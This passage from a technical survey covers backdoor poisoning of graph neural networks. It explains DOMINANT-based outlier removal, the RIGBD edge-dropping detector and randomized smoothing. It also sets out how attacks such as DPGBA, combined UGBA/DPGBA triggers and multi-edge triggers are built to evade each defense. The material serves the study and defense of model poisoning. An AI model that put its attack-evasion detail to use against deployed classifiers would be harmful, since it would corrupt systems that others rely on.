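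For graphs where neighbors differ, Zhang and Zitnik proposed comparing nodes' structural roles instead of their features. They counted how often each node occurs in small patterns such as triangles and stars, and used those counts to compute similarity in GNNGuard. On synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, whose labels depended only on structural role, this raised a GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 38.5% to 71.5%. They did not test it against backdoors, and an attacker who chooses the edges inside a trigger can also partly control those counts.

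## Removing outlier nodes by reconstruction error

Prune compares only the directions of two feature vectors, so UGBA's triggers can pass it with features much larger than those of real nodes. Outlier detection (OD) instead examines each node as a whole. The defender trains a neural network to compress and rebuild the poisoned graph, then deletes the nodes that the network rebuilds worst. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) introduced OD as a defense against graph backdoors, alongside an attack that defeats it. Prune was also introduced in a paper that presented an attack against it that succeeds.

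### How OD scores and removes nodes

The network is DOMINANT, which Ding and colleagues published in 2019 as a general tool for finding anomalies in graphs. It is an autoencoder, a network with one part (the encoder) that compresses the input and another (the decoder) that tries to restore the original. *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) describes DOMINANT as a graph convolutional encoder with two decoders. The encoder turns each node into a short vector, using the features of the node and its neighbors. From these vectors, one decoder rebuilds the adjacency matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and the other rebuilds the feature matrix $\mathbf{X}$. Training minimizes

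$$(1-\alpha)\lVert\mathbf{A}-\hat{\mathbf{A}}\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{X}-\hat{\mathbf{X}}\rVert_F^2,$$

where hats mark the rebuilt matrices, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between features and edges. After training, each node gets a score equal to its own share of the error:

$$\text{score}(i)=(1-\alpha)\lVert\mathbf{a}_i-\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i\rVert_2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\rVert_2.$$

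Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the row of $\mathbf{A}$ that lists node $i$'s edges.

Reconstruction error is informative because the model compresses each node. A node in PubMed has 500 features. In PyGOD, an open-source library for graph outlier detection, Liu's *Source code for pygod.detector.dominant* compresses each node into 64 numbers by default. These cannot store everything, so training keeps the patterns that reduce the error for most nodes, and nodes that do not follow those patterns are reconstructed poorly.

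Zhang and Dai's defense has five steps:

1. Train DOMINANT on the poisoned graph, triggers included.
2. Compute every node's score.
3. Set a threshold $\tau$ that 3% of the nodes exceed, and delete those nodes.
4. Train the GNN on what remains.
5. At prediction, score the new nodes with the same autoencoder, and delete any that exceed the same $\tau$.

Step 5 keeps the old threshold because deleting a fixed share of the unseen graph's nodes could leave most of the triggers in place. On PubMed, the unseen graph has about 3,900 nodes. If the attacker attaches three-node triggers to half of them, the graph gains about 5,900 trigger nodes, which then make up most of it. Deleting the 3% of nodes with the highest reconstruction error would remove only about 300. An autoencoder trained from scratch on that graph would also learn the triggers as normal.

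The 3% cut removes many clean nodes from the training graph even if OD ranks every trigger node above every clean one. The table shows how many in that case, for Zhang and Dai's attack budgets of 10, 40, 160 and 565 victims.

| Dataset | Nodes in poisoned training graph | Nodes OD deletes | Trigger nodes | Clean nodes deleted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,196 | 66 | 30 | 36 |
| PubMed | 15,894 | 477 | 120 | 357 |
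| Flickr | 71,880 | 2,156 | 480 | 1,676 |
| OGB-arxiv | 137,169 | 4,115 | 1,695 | 2,420 |

A fixed percentage can also be too small. With 40 victims on Cora, the larger budget in this literature, there are 120 trigger nodes, but a 3% cut deletes only 69 nodes. PyGOD also sets its threshold from the user's guess at the share of outliers, 10% by default, and a defender usually has no basis for that guess.

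### Why generated triggers tend to be outliers

In the three-feature example from the previous section, OD catches a trigger that cosine similarity misses. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds every node near the victim as (1, 0.9, 0.05), the average of the victim and its real neighbor. The real neighbor, (1, 0.8, 0.1), then has a feature error of 0.11. The crude trigger, (0, 0.2, 3), has an error of 3.19, and the aligned trigger, (5, 5, 0.5), has an error of 5.75. OD therefore ranks the aligned trigger as the worst outlier of the three, although it passed Prune most easily.

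A real autoencoder receives the trigger's features as input and would partly scale up its output to match, so the gap would be smaller than in this example. But the score measures absolute error, not error relative to a vector's length. If the network's output grows in proportion to its input, a vector five times as long still produces an error five times as large.

Attackers' generators make such conspicuous nodes because their training loss falls when the surrogate model assigns triggered nodes to the target class with more confidence, and larger trigger features make this easier. Larger features also give the model a simple rule to learn. No clean node has features in that range, so the model can connect them with the target class without changing its predictions elsewhere. Zhang and Dai call this a shortcut, and argue that a generator with no constraint on its output will use it. GTA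 has no such constraint, and UGBA constrains the direction of its trigger features but not their size.

To check this, Zhang and Dai plotted the PubMed features in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which projects high-dimensional data onto the directions in which it varies most. The triggers from GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean nodes.

### The PubMed test

Zhang and Dai then ran OD on PubMed with 40 victims, three-node triggers and a GCN, averaging five runs.

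| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, OD |
|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 30.4% | 29.6% |
| SBA-Gen | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| GTA | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 92.3% | 0.0% |

OD eliminated the two strong attacks, GTA and UGBA, but had little effect on the two versions of SBA because their trigger features already resemble those of real nodes. This did not matter on PubMed, where SBA's ASR was below chance. On OGB-arxiv, however, SBA-Gen's ASR, averaged over three GNN architectures, was 43.4% without a defense and 42.3% with OD, both far above chance. An attacker can therefore evade OD with ordinary features and no optimization, although the attack is then much weaker than GTA or UGBA.

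Although OD removed the triggers, the ASRs of exactly zero in Zhang and Dai's evaluation look too low, since even a clean model assigns some nodes to the target class. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense that found every GTA and UGBA trigger on PubMed, and the model still assigned 3.8% of the triggered nodes to the target class. Zhang and Dai may have counted an attack as failed whenever OD deleted the trigger or the victim, whatever the model would have predicted.

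Liu, Huang and colleagues also measured which nodes OD flags, counting only the trigger nodes directly connected to a victim. OD found all of these for GTA and UGBA on five of six datasets, but none on the sixth, a physics co-authorship network. Its precision was between 3% and 15%, which is about what a fixed 3% cut allows. It found no trigger nodes from SBA or from DPGBA, the attack that Zhang and Dai designed to pass OD. In some runs, GTA's ASR stayed high even though OD had found its triggers. A later section discusses this conflict.

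### How DPGBA passes

The Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack (DPGBA) makes in-distribution triggers, whose features follow the distribution of clean nodes. Zhang and Dai define a trigger $g_i$ as in-distribution when $f_o(g_i)<\tau$, where $f_o$ is an outlier detector trained on the poisoned graph.

The attacker cannot train directly against the defender's detector, which does not exist until the attack is over. DPGBA substitutes a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell clean nodes from triggers while the generator learns to make triggers that the discriminator misclassifies. This is the method of generative adversarial networks, which researchers developed to produce realistic images. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

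$$\min_{\theta_g}\max_{\theta_d}\ \sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_s}\log f_d(v)+\sum_{g\in\mathcal{T}_P}\log\big(1-f_d(g)\big).$$

Here $f_d$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a node is real, $\theta_d$ and $\theta_g$ are the parameters of the discriminator and the generator, and $\mathcal{T}_P$ is the set of triggers. If the generator makes a trigger with very large feature values, the discriminator soon learns to give it a low probability, and the generator has to adjust its triggers.

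The set $\mathcal{V}_s$ contains only some of the clean nodes. Real graphs contain outliers, and a generator could fool the discriminator by imitating them, but OD would then delete the generated nodes. So the attacker first trains DOMINANT, the same model OD uses, on the clean graph and keeps only nodes whose reconstruction error is below $\mu+\gamma\delta$, where $\mu$ is the mean error and $\delta$ the standard deviation. Zhang and Dai set $\gamma$ to 1 on Cora and to 0.01 on the other three datasets, where the threshold excludes almost every node with an above-average error.

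This constraint makes the attack weaker, because it closes off the shortcut. DPGBA adds two objectives to recover the lost strength.

The first acts on embeddings, the vectors that the surrogate model computes for nodes just before its final prediction. One term makes the embeddings of different triggered nodes similar to each other, so that the trigger outweighs whatever was distinctive about each victim. Another term moves those embeddings toward the target class. For a triggered node $\tilde v_i$ and a clean node $v_j$ of the target class, it equals

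$$-\log\frac{S(\tilde v_i,v_j)}{S(\tilde v_i,v_j)+\sum_k S(\tilde v_i,v_k)},$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and the sum runs over clean nodes $v_k$ of other classes. Suppose the similarity to the target-class node is 0.9, and the similarities to two other nodes are 0.1 and 0.2. The term is then 0.29. If the three similarities are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, it rises to 1.79. The trigger node's features can therefore stay ordinary as long as their effect on the victim's embedding is strong.

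The second objective gives the most weight to the hardest nodes. It multiplies each node's loss by $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the surrogate currently assigns to the target class for that node with a trigger attached. A node with $p=0.1$ gets a weight of 0.90, and a node with $p=0.9$ gets 0.41.

DPGBA updates the discriminator 20 times for each generator update, but the extra computation is modest. Training took 60.6 seconds on OGB-arxiv, about 19 seconds longer than for UGBA.

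### DPGBA against OD

Zhang and Dai tested GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on four datasets and three GNN architectures, with five runs for each combination. Without a defense, GTA and UGBA had average ASRs between 88.1% and 98.2%. With OD, both fell to zero on every dataset. DPGBA lost at most about three points:

| Dataset | DPGBA, no defense | DPGBA, OD |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| PubMed | 92.6% | 91.8% |
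| Flickr | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.1% | 92.4% |

Zhang and Dai plotted the reconstruction errors of clean nodes and DPGBA's triggers on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, and the triggers lay close to the clean mean. Deleting the 10% of nodes with the highest errors, rather than 3%, would therefore remove thousands more clean nodes but few triggers. A defender would have to delete a large part of the graph to remove the triggers.

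Zhang and Dai replaced DOMINANT with five other graph outlier detectors, but DPGBA's ASR against a GCN stayed between 90.9% and 98.6%. Most of the five also rely on reconstruction, so the experiment tested few detectors of other kinds.

Zhang and Dai also removed parts of the attack one at a time, on PubMed and OGB-arxiv. Without the discriminator, DPGBA did well against an undefended model, but OD eliminated almost all of its triggers. Without the embedding objective, ASR was lower whether or not OD was used. On Flickr, they varied the weights of the two parts from 0.01 to 100. With no defense, a heavier weight on the discriminator reduced ASR, and a heavier weight on the embedding objective raised it. They advise an attacker who expects OD to set the discriminator's weight to at least 1 and keep the other weight close to it. Evading OD therefore lowers ASR somewhat, but an attacker can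 recover most of the loss.

A defender might combine Prune and OD because they check different properties, but an attacker can also combine the constraints used to evade each one. When Zhang and Dai added UGBA's cosine penalty to DPGBA, the attack kept an ASR between 88.6% and 94.7% under Prune. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested a mixture of UGBA and DPGBA on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Flickr. On all four, its ASR was at least 92% under OD, which found no trigger nodes, and at least 81% under Prune. They ran the two defenses separately, but a trigger that passes each test individually would probably pass the combination.

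### Triggers that teach the autoencoder

OD trains its autoencoder on the poisoned graph, so the triggers influence the model meant to detect them. *A Survey of Graph-based Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Distributed Systems* (2022) explains that an autoencoder trained on data containing anomalies learns to reconstruct them too, which lowers their reconstruction errors and makes detection worse. One remedy, the Robust Deep Autoencoder, adds a filter layer that separates anomalous data points from the rest of the input.

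Triggers can exploit this especially well because they repeat. Liu, Huang and colleagues compared the trigger nodes that connect to victims on Cora and found that GTA's and DPGBA's were almost all copies of a single feature vector, even though the generators are meant to tailor each trigger to its victim. They note that many identical triggers could cause the autoencoder to learn that vector.

In the three-feature example, the aligned trigger adds about 33 to the squared error and the real neighbor about 0.01, so fitting one trigger reduces the loss as much as fitting thousands of ordinary nodes. The autoencoder can also fit a hundred copies of one outlier by learning a single pattern, whereas a hundred unrelated outliers would each take up some of its limited capacity. A larger attack budget adds more copies, so learning that pattern reduces the loss further.

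It is less clear how often near-identical triggers escape OD because they resemble one another. Liu, Huang and colleagues raised the possibility but did not measure it separately. In their tests, OD flagged all of GTA's triggers on Cora, so ten near-identical triggers were not enough to escape detection there. OD misses DPGBA's triggers, which are also near-identical, but DPGBA's discriminator alone could account for that.

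Two later defenses use reconstruction error more carefully. Liu, Huang and colleagues first remove groups of suspiciously similar nodes and only then train an autoencoder. They treat the 10% of nodes with the lowest error as a sample of clean nodes. Yang and colleagues reverse the logic of OD and treat easily rebuilt nodes as suspects. Their autoencoder rebuilds a node's features using only the nodes around it. Real neighbors give only a rough idea of a node's features, whereas the nodes of one trigger come from the same generator and predict each other well. The suspicion score is one divided by the error. A low error can therefore point to an attack, at least when the autoencoder cannot see the node's own features. The section after next explains both defenses.

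### What an outlier score can establish

Outlier detection research outside the backdoor literature gives a sense of how far to trust DOMINANT. In *BOND*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2022) compared 14 detectors on nine datasets using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random outlier above a random ordinary node. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Liu, Dou and colleagues planted two kinds of outliers in clean graphs. Structural outliers are groups of nodes with unusually many edges among themselves, and DOMINANT's average AUC on these was 93% or more. Contextual outliers are nodes whose features differ from those of their neighbors, and its average on these was only 69% to 72%. They gave each contextual outlier the features of a dissimilar node in the same graph, so, like an in-distribution trigger, it had ordinary features in the wrong place. An AUC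 of 70% would be of little use to a defender who deletes only the 3% of nodes with the highest error. A plain autoencoder that ignored edges scored between 89% and 99% on the contextual outliers but close to 50% on the structural ones, and no method reached 85% on both.

Naturally occurring outliers were harder still to detect. DOMINANT's average AUC was 85% on Weibo, a social network where outliers have almost nothing in common with their neighbors, 73% on Enron, and between 47% and 56% on Reddit, Disney and Books. Reddit's outliers had about the same connection density and similarity to neighbors as other nodes, so the graph's structure did not distinguish them. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) attributes such weak results to the objective, because reconstructing the input is a generic task not designed for finding anomalies.

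Tuning is also difficult because the defender has no labeled triggers with which to choose the weight $\alpha$, the network size or the cutoff. DOMINANT's AUC on Weibo varied across settings with a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. Large graphs are another problem because DOMINANT rebuilds every possible edge. For the OGB-arxiv training graph, that means a matrix of about 18 billion entries. At four bytes each, these need about 73 GB, more than the 48 GB on the graphics card that Zhang and Dai used. PyGOD's code can process nodes in batches to get around this, but DOMINANT still ran out of memory on the largest graph in Liu, Dou and colleagues' comparison, which has 3.7 million nodes.

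A high reconstruction error shows that a node is unusual, but unusual nodes are common in clean graphs. OD deletes 3% of the nodes whether or not anyone has attacked the graph, so the defender cannot tell from its output whether there is a backdoor. A low error shows only that the node resembles the nodes most common in the autoencoder's training data, and an attacker can create nodes that do.

The score also barely helps detect victims, because the label is the only false part of a victim's own data and DOMINANT does not use labels. OD can flag a victim indirectly when a trigger's large features pass through the encoder and worsen the victim's reconstruction, but an in-distribution trigger has little such effect. DOMINANT also does not use the classifier's predictions, although an attack succeeds only if the trigger changes them.

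## Finding poisoned nodes by dropping edges at random

A trigger can pass both Prune and OD, but it still has to change the model's prediction for the victim. *Robustness-Inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes RIGBD, a defense that looks for this change. It relies on the observation that removing the edge between a victim and its trigger shifts the model's prediction for the victim far more than removing an edge between two clean nodes shifts the prediction for either node.

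The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities $p$ before the removal and $q$ after it:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0 when they agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose a victim has four real neighbors and one trigger node attached, and the model gives the target class a probability of 0.88. Removing the trigger edge lowers that probability to 0.12, which gives a KL divergence of 1.52. When a clean node loses one neighbor, the probability of its own class might fall from 0.80 to 0.70, which gives a KL divergence of 0.026, about sixty times smaller.

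This signal does not depend on what the trigger looks like. UGBA can make trigger nodes similar to the victim and DPGBA can give them ordinary features, but both attacks still need the trigger edge to have enough influence to flip the prediction. The signal does require a trigger edge. SPEAR adds no edges, and Pan and Chen found that deleting edges around its victims changes predictions no more than deleting edges around clean nodes.

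### Testing edges one at a time

The obvious way to use this observation is to delete each edge in turn, rerun the model and record the shift, but this has two problems.

One problem with deleting edges one at a time is the amount of computation. With $L$ layers and $d$ neighbors per node, recomputing a single prediction involves about $d^L$ nodes. A node in OGB-arxiv has about 14 neighbors, so that is about 200 nodes for a two-layer model and 2,700 for a three-layer one, and the defender must repeat the computation for each of the node's 14 edges. Deleting many edges in the same run would save time, but the effects of nearby deletions would mix. Zhang and colleagues measured 42.56 seconds for the one-at-a-time method and 0.09 seconds for the random method they use instead.

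The other problem is that an attacker can hide the effect with a second trigger edge. To see how, take a simple model that averages one number over a node's neighbors. Each real neighbor contributes 0 and each trigger node contributes 10, and the model turns the average $z$ into a probability for the target class with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-2(z-1)})$. These values reproduce the 0.88 and 0.12 of the example above. Now attach three trigger nodes to the victim instead of one, each by its own edge:

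| Trigger edges left | Average $z$ | Probability of target class | KL divergence from the full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.29 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.991 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.11 |

Deleting any single trigger edge produces a shift of 0.005, smaller than the clean node's. The defender would have to delete all three together, without knowing which edges they are or how many there are. A node with 14 edges has 91 pairs of edges and 364 triples.

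### The RIGBD algorithm

RIGBD deletes many edges at once, at random, and repeats this several times. Its detection stage has these steps:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph in the ordinary way, so that it learns the backdoor. Record its prediction $p_i$ for each labeled node $v_i$.
2. Delete every edge in the graph independently with probability $\beta$, and run the trained model on what remains. Call the new prediction $p_i^{(k)}$.
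3. Repeat step 2 for $K$ rounds, starting from the full graph each time.
4. Add up each node's shifts:

$$s(v_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,p_i^{(k)}\big).$$

5. Rank the labeled nodes by $s$, and treat those at the top as suspected victims.

Zhang and colleagues call the score prediction variance, although it is a sum of divergences, not a statistical variance. The model trains only once. Each round is a single pass over the whole graph that tests every node at once, so 20 rounds take 20 passes, regardless of the number of edges. But the effects of nearby deletions mix, and clean nodes' predictions also change in every round. The method works if those predictions change much less than the victims' do.

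RIGBD identifies victim nodes but not trigger nodes. Its second stage, covered in a later section, trains a new model to be less confident in the target class on the suspected victims.

### Why RIGBD leaves out self-connections

A standard GCN gives each node an edge to itself. RIGBD leaves out this self-connection because of the victim's false label.

A model with self-connections can fit a victim's target-class label by learning to respond to the trigger or by memorizing the victim's own features. Memorizing is easy on a dataset like Cora, where each node has more than 1,400 features and few nodes have labels. To the extent that the model memorizes, the victim's prediction stays at the target class even when the trigger is gone, and its score falls. Random deletion never removes the self-connection, so the self-connection would hold the prediction steady in every round. Without self-connections,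 a node's prediction depends on its neighbors, and the trigger is the neighbor that most affects a victim's prediction.

Dropping edges at random can remove all of a clean node's neighbors, leaving it with nothing to base a prediction on. This makes clean nodes with few neighbors harder to tell from victims.

### The theoretical argument

Zhang and colleagues support the method with three theorems comparing how far random edge dropping moves clean nodes and victims. The argument for clean nodes relies on sampling. A GNN layer averages over a node's neighbors, and dropping edges at random leaves a random sample of them. If the neighbors come from one population, the average of a large sample is close to the average of all of them.

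A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, makes this precise. Let each of $n$ neighbors contribute an independent value between $-B$ and $B$. The probability that their average lies at least $t$ away from its expected value is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{n\,t^2}{2B^2}\right).$$

With $B=1$ and $t=0.5$, the bound is 1.3% for a node with 40 neighbors. Dropping half the edges leaves about 20 neighbors and raises the bound to 16%. For a node with four neighbors, the bound exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

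The neighbors sampled for a victim can include both real neighbors and trigger nodes, whose features the attacker chose. When a round removes every trigger edge, only real neighbors remain. The victim then looks like any other node of its true class, so a model that classifies clean nodes well will usually move its prediction back toward that class. With enough rounds, this happens at least once for almost every victim.

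The argument requires that the neighbors' features be bounded and roughly independent of one another, that nodes of the same class draw their neighbors from similar distributions, and that the model rely on the trigger rather than on anything else about the victim. Real graphs satisfy the independence condition only loosely. In a citation graph, for example, two papers that cite the same paper often cite each other. The theory therefore explains why the ranking should work on well-connected nodes but does not guarantee a particular recall.

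### How many rounds, and how many edges to drop

If a trigger has $m$ edges to its victim, one round removes all of them with probability $\beta^m$. The probability that this happens at least once in $K$ rounds is

$$1-(1-\beta^m)^K.$$

| Trigger edges $m$ | $\beta=0.1$, $K=2$ | $\beta=0.1$, $K=20$ | $\beta=0.5$, $K=5$ | $\beta=0.5$, $K=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 87.8% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
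| 2 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 76.3% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 48.7% | 93.1% |

When half of all edges are dropped in each round, five rounds find nearly all victims that have one trigger edge. With two trigger edges, five rounds miss about a quarter of the victims, and 20 rounds miss almost none.

When Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD at a weak setting, with $\beta=0.1$ and $K=2$, its recall was 17.4%, close to the 19.0% that the formula gives for a single trigger edge. This suggests that most triggers in their test had one influential edge to the victim, and that RIGBD found a victim mainly when a round removed that edge. One matching number is weak evidence, though, and recall also depends on where the defender cuts off the ranking.

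A single round without the trigger raises the victim's score, but the formula is optimistic because clean nodes also collect a small shift in every round. Over many rounds, the ranking depends on the average shift per round. In the simple model above, a victim with one trigger edge shifts by 1.52 in half of the rounds, an average of 0.76. A victim with three trigger edges shifts by 2.11 in one round out of eight, an average of only 0.26. A clean node whose predictions move by 0.3 per round would rank above the victim with three trigger edges. More rounds would not change this, since they only reduce random variation.

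A higher $\beta$ helps more than a higher $K$ when triggers have several edges. At $\beta=0.8$, a round removes all the edges of a three-edge trigger 51% of the time. But it also removes most of the real neighbors, so predictions for clean nodes shift more.

Removing only some of the trigger edges helps the defender less when the same round also removes real edges. Suppose a round deletes two of the three trigger edges and two of the four real ones. The average over the remaining three neighbors is $10/3$, and the target class still has a probability of 0.99. The remaining trigger node has more influence than it would if all four real neighbors were still there.

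### Reading the target class and the cutoff off the ranking

The ranking can also be used to identify the target class and estimate roughly how many victims there are, because the attacker gave every victim the same label. If the scores separate victims from clean nodes, the nodes at the top of the list share one label, which is the target class. The cutoff belongs where the labels become mixed, because that is where clean nodes of all classes begin.

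A rule for finding the end of the run has to tolerate some noise. If the ten highest-ranked nodes have the labels T, T, T, T, A, T, T, B, C, A, where T is the target class, a defender who stops at the first non-target label flags four nodes. A defender who stops only after three non-target labels in a row continues to the tenth node and flags the six nodes labeled T.

Yang and colleagues apply this rule to a ranking built from different scores, and they tested how the number of consecutive other labels required before stopping affects the results. Averaged over their attacks on Cora, stopping at the first other label gave a recall of 91.5% and a precision of 95.7% for victims. Stopping only after five in a row raised recall to 94.5% and lowered precision to 90.6%. The attack success rate stayed below 2% throughout.

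The rule wrongly flags fewer clean nodes on graphs with many classes. If the classes are equal in size and the clean nodes below the victims come in random order, the defender wrongly flags an average of 0.08 clean nodes on OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, and about 2.4 on PubMed, which has three. On OGB-arxiv, three nodes in a row with other labels appear almost immediately, whereas on PubMed one clean node in three has the target label by chance.

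Some nodes rank highest even in a clean graph, so a high rank alone doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. Yang and colleagues therefore test whether the scores form two separate groups before they look at labels. If not, they flag nothing and keep the normally trained model. Otherwise, they find the largest gap between neighboring scores in the top 10% of the list and keep only labels that at least five nodes above the gap share. A similar check would suit RIGBD, whose scores should also fall into two groups on a poisoned graph.

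### Detection results

Zhang and colleagues report recall of 84.9% to 95.6% and precision of 90.3% to 96.3% on OGB-arxiv, depending on the attack. After the second training stage, the attack success rate was at most 0.34%.

By these figures, RIGBD missed about 25 to 85 of the 565 victims at the larger budget and wrongly flagged about 20 to 60 clean nodes. OD, at its standard 3% cutoff, deletes at least 2,420 clean nodes from the same graph. RIGBD's precision is the clearest advantage of using the model's predictions, because an unusual clean node's prediction usually doesn't collapse when the node loses an edge or two.

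If a defender only deleted the suspects and retrained, the missed victims would leave dozens of poisoned examples in the training set. The second stage instead trains the model away from the target class, which explains why the defense works despite the missed victims and why the attack success rate of 0.34% is well below the 2.5% that random guessing would give with 40 classes.

An attacker who knows about RIGBD can try to evade it by adding edges to the trigger. DPGBA's triggers on OGB-arxiv already have three, and Yang and colleagues point out that the trigger nodes can also be linked to one another. When a round removes some of these edges, the others still carry the trigger's influence, so the prediction barely changes. With five edges to the victim and $\beta=0.5$, a round removes them all only 3% of the time. But the extra edges make the trigger easier to detect in other ways. Each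 one must pass Prune, and sparse graphs rarely contain a small group of nodes that all link to each other and to the same victim.

Yang and colleagues also found that RIGBD is sensitive to the attack's settings. It reduced UGBA's attack success rate to 0.44% with 40 victims and a similarity threshold of 0.5, but the rate was 92.44% with 10 victims and a threshold of 0.1. They attribute RIGBD's failures to redundant edges in strong attacks, but this failure occurred with the smaller budget of 10 victims, so redundancy does not obviously explain it. The cutoff may be a better explanation, because with so few victims, a few clean nodes with high scores are enough to break up the run of target labels at the top of the list.

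### Nodes with few neighbors

Among clean nodes, those with few neighbors are the most likely to get high scores. A clean node with $n$ neighbors loses all of them in a round with probability $\beta^n$, the same formula as for a victim losing all its trigger edges. With $\beta=0.5$, a node with one neighbor loses it in half of all rounds. A node with four neighbors loses all of them in 6% of rounds, and a node with 14 almost never does.

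Since the model has no self-connections, a node without neighbors gets the same default prediction whatever its own features are. Suppose that a clean node on Cora has a probability of 0.9 for its own class, and equal probabilities for all seven classes after losing all its neighbors. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 1.44, nearly as large as the 1.52 of the victim in the first example. Averaged over rounds, a clean node with one neighbor scores 0.72 and a victim with one trigger edge scores 0.76.

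Labels partly solve this problem. Clean nodes with few neighbors come from all classes, so most of them do not have the target label and RIGBD can ignore them. Those with the target label look just like victims. Treating them as victims does little harm if the second stage merely lowers the model's confidence on them, but more if the defender deletes them.

The problem is worse on sparse graphs. Nodes in Cora have four neighbors on average, and fewer in the training graph. In OGB-arxiv, nodes average about 14 neighbors, so RIGBD can drop half of the edges without isolating most clean nodes. The best $\beta$ therefore depends on the graph. It must be high enough to remove every trigger edge in some rounds, but low enough that most clean nodes keep several neighbors.

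Attackers cannot easily evade random edge dropping by choosing which nodes to attack. UGBA favors nodes with few neighbors, where little clean evidence counteracts the trigger. But the prediction for such a node depends almost entirely on the trigger, so dropping the trigger edge changes it sharply.

### Graphs without homophily

Prune assumes that connected nodes are alike (homophily). RIGBD makes the weaker assumption that different random samples of a node's neighbors lead the model to the same prediction, which can also hold without homophily.

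In a graph where buyers link only to sellers and sellers only to buyers, neighbors never share a label, so a filter that looks for similar neighbors would treat every edge as suspicious. But if a buyer with ten neighbors loses five at random, the other five are still sellers, and the model can still classify the node as a buyer. The clean node's prediction stays stable, and only losing a trigger edge can make a prediction collapse.

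RIGBD's signal should weaken when a node's neighbors are a random mixture that doesn't depend on the node's class. Each random sample of edges then gives the model different evidence, so its predictions for clean nodes change from round to round. Good classifiers for such graphs rely heavily on the node's own features, which RIGBD's detection model does not use directly because it has no self-connections. A defender may have to choose between a detection model that classifies clean nodes poorly and one that memorizes victims.

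### Randomized smoothing

Defenses dropped edges at random before RIGBD. In randomized smoothing, the defender runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph at prediction time and outputs the most commonly predicted class. RIGBD measures how much the predictions disagree across copies, which smoothing ignores.

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses smoothing to defend against changes to a graph's edges. For each pair of nodes, the method keeps the pair's status with a fixed probability and otherwise flips it, which deletes an existing edge or creates a false one. They can then prove that changing up to a certain number of edges cannot change the class that wins the vote over these random graphs. On Cora, a smoothed GCN classified 55% of nodes correctly with such a guarantee against 5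 changed edges, 50% against 10 and 49% against 15. An ordinary GCN reaches about 83% on Cora without a guarantee.

Flipping works poorly on graphs because most pairs of nodes have no edge. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs and 5,429 edges, so flipping just 1% of pairs adds about 36,600 false edges. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) addresses this by using separate noise for edges and non-edges. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) only deletes edges, each with probability $\beta$. RIGBD uses the same noise, and the two papers share several authors. Lin and colleagues applied it to models that learn node representations without labels, and on OGB-arxiv they obtained a certified accuracy of 43.96% against an attacker who adds up to ten edges.

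Deleting edges protects a prediction because the attacker's messages often fail to arrive. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, make this the basis of their guarantee. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one message from the attacker's nodes reaches the target node. The attacker can then raise or lower any class's share of the votes by at most $\Delta$, so the winner is safe if

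$$p_{\text{first}}-\Delta>p_{\text{second}}+\Delta,$$

where $p_{\text{first}}$ and $p_{\text{second}}$ are the clean vote shares of the two leading classes. No guarantee is possible when $\Delta$ is 0.5 or more, because even a unanimous vote could change.

Scholten and colleagues consider attackers who change the features of existing nodes, but the same reasoning covers an attached trigger. If a copy of the graph lacks all $m$ trigger edges, the model sees only what it could have seen on the clean graph. So $\Delta=1-\beta^m$:

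| Trigger edges $m$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.7$ | $\beta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

RIGBD can find victims with one trigger edge at $\beta=0.5$, but randomized smoothing can't guarantee anything at that rate. At $\beta=0.8$, smoothing can give a guarantee against a three-edge trigger only for nodes whose clean vote is almost unanimous. Zhang and colleagues included randomized smoothing among their baselines with $\beta$ at 0.7 and 0.8, where the vote begins to resist a one-edge trigger.

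Such high drop rates make clean nodes harder to classify. At $\beta=0.8$, a Cora node with four neighbors keeps fewer than one of them on average, and 41% of the copies leave it with none. The model must therefore classify most nodes from very little evidence and repeat this many times for each prediction. RIGBD drops edges only while it looks for poisoned nodes in the training graph. Its final model then classifies each new node in a single pass, with all of the node's edges in place.

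## Detecting triggers by their similarity to each other and their influence

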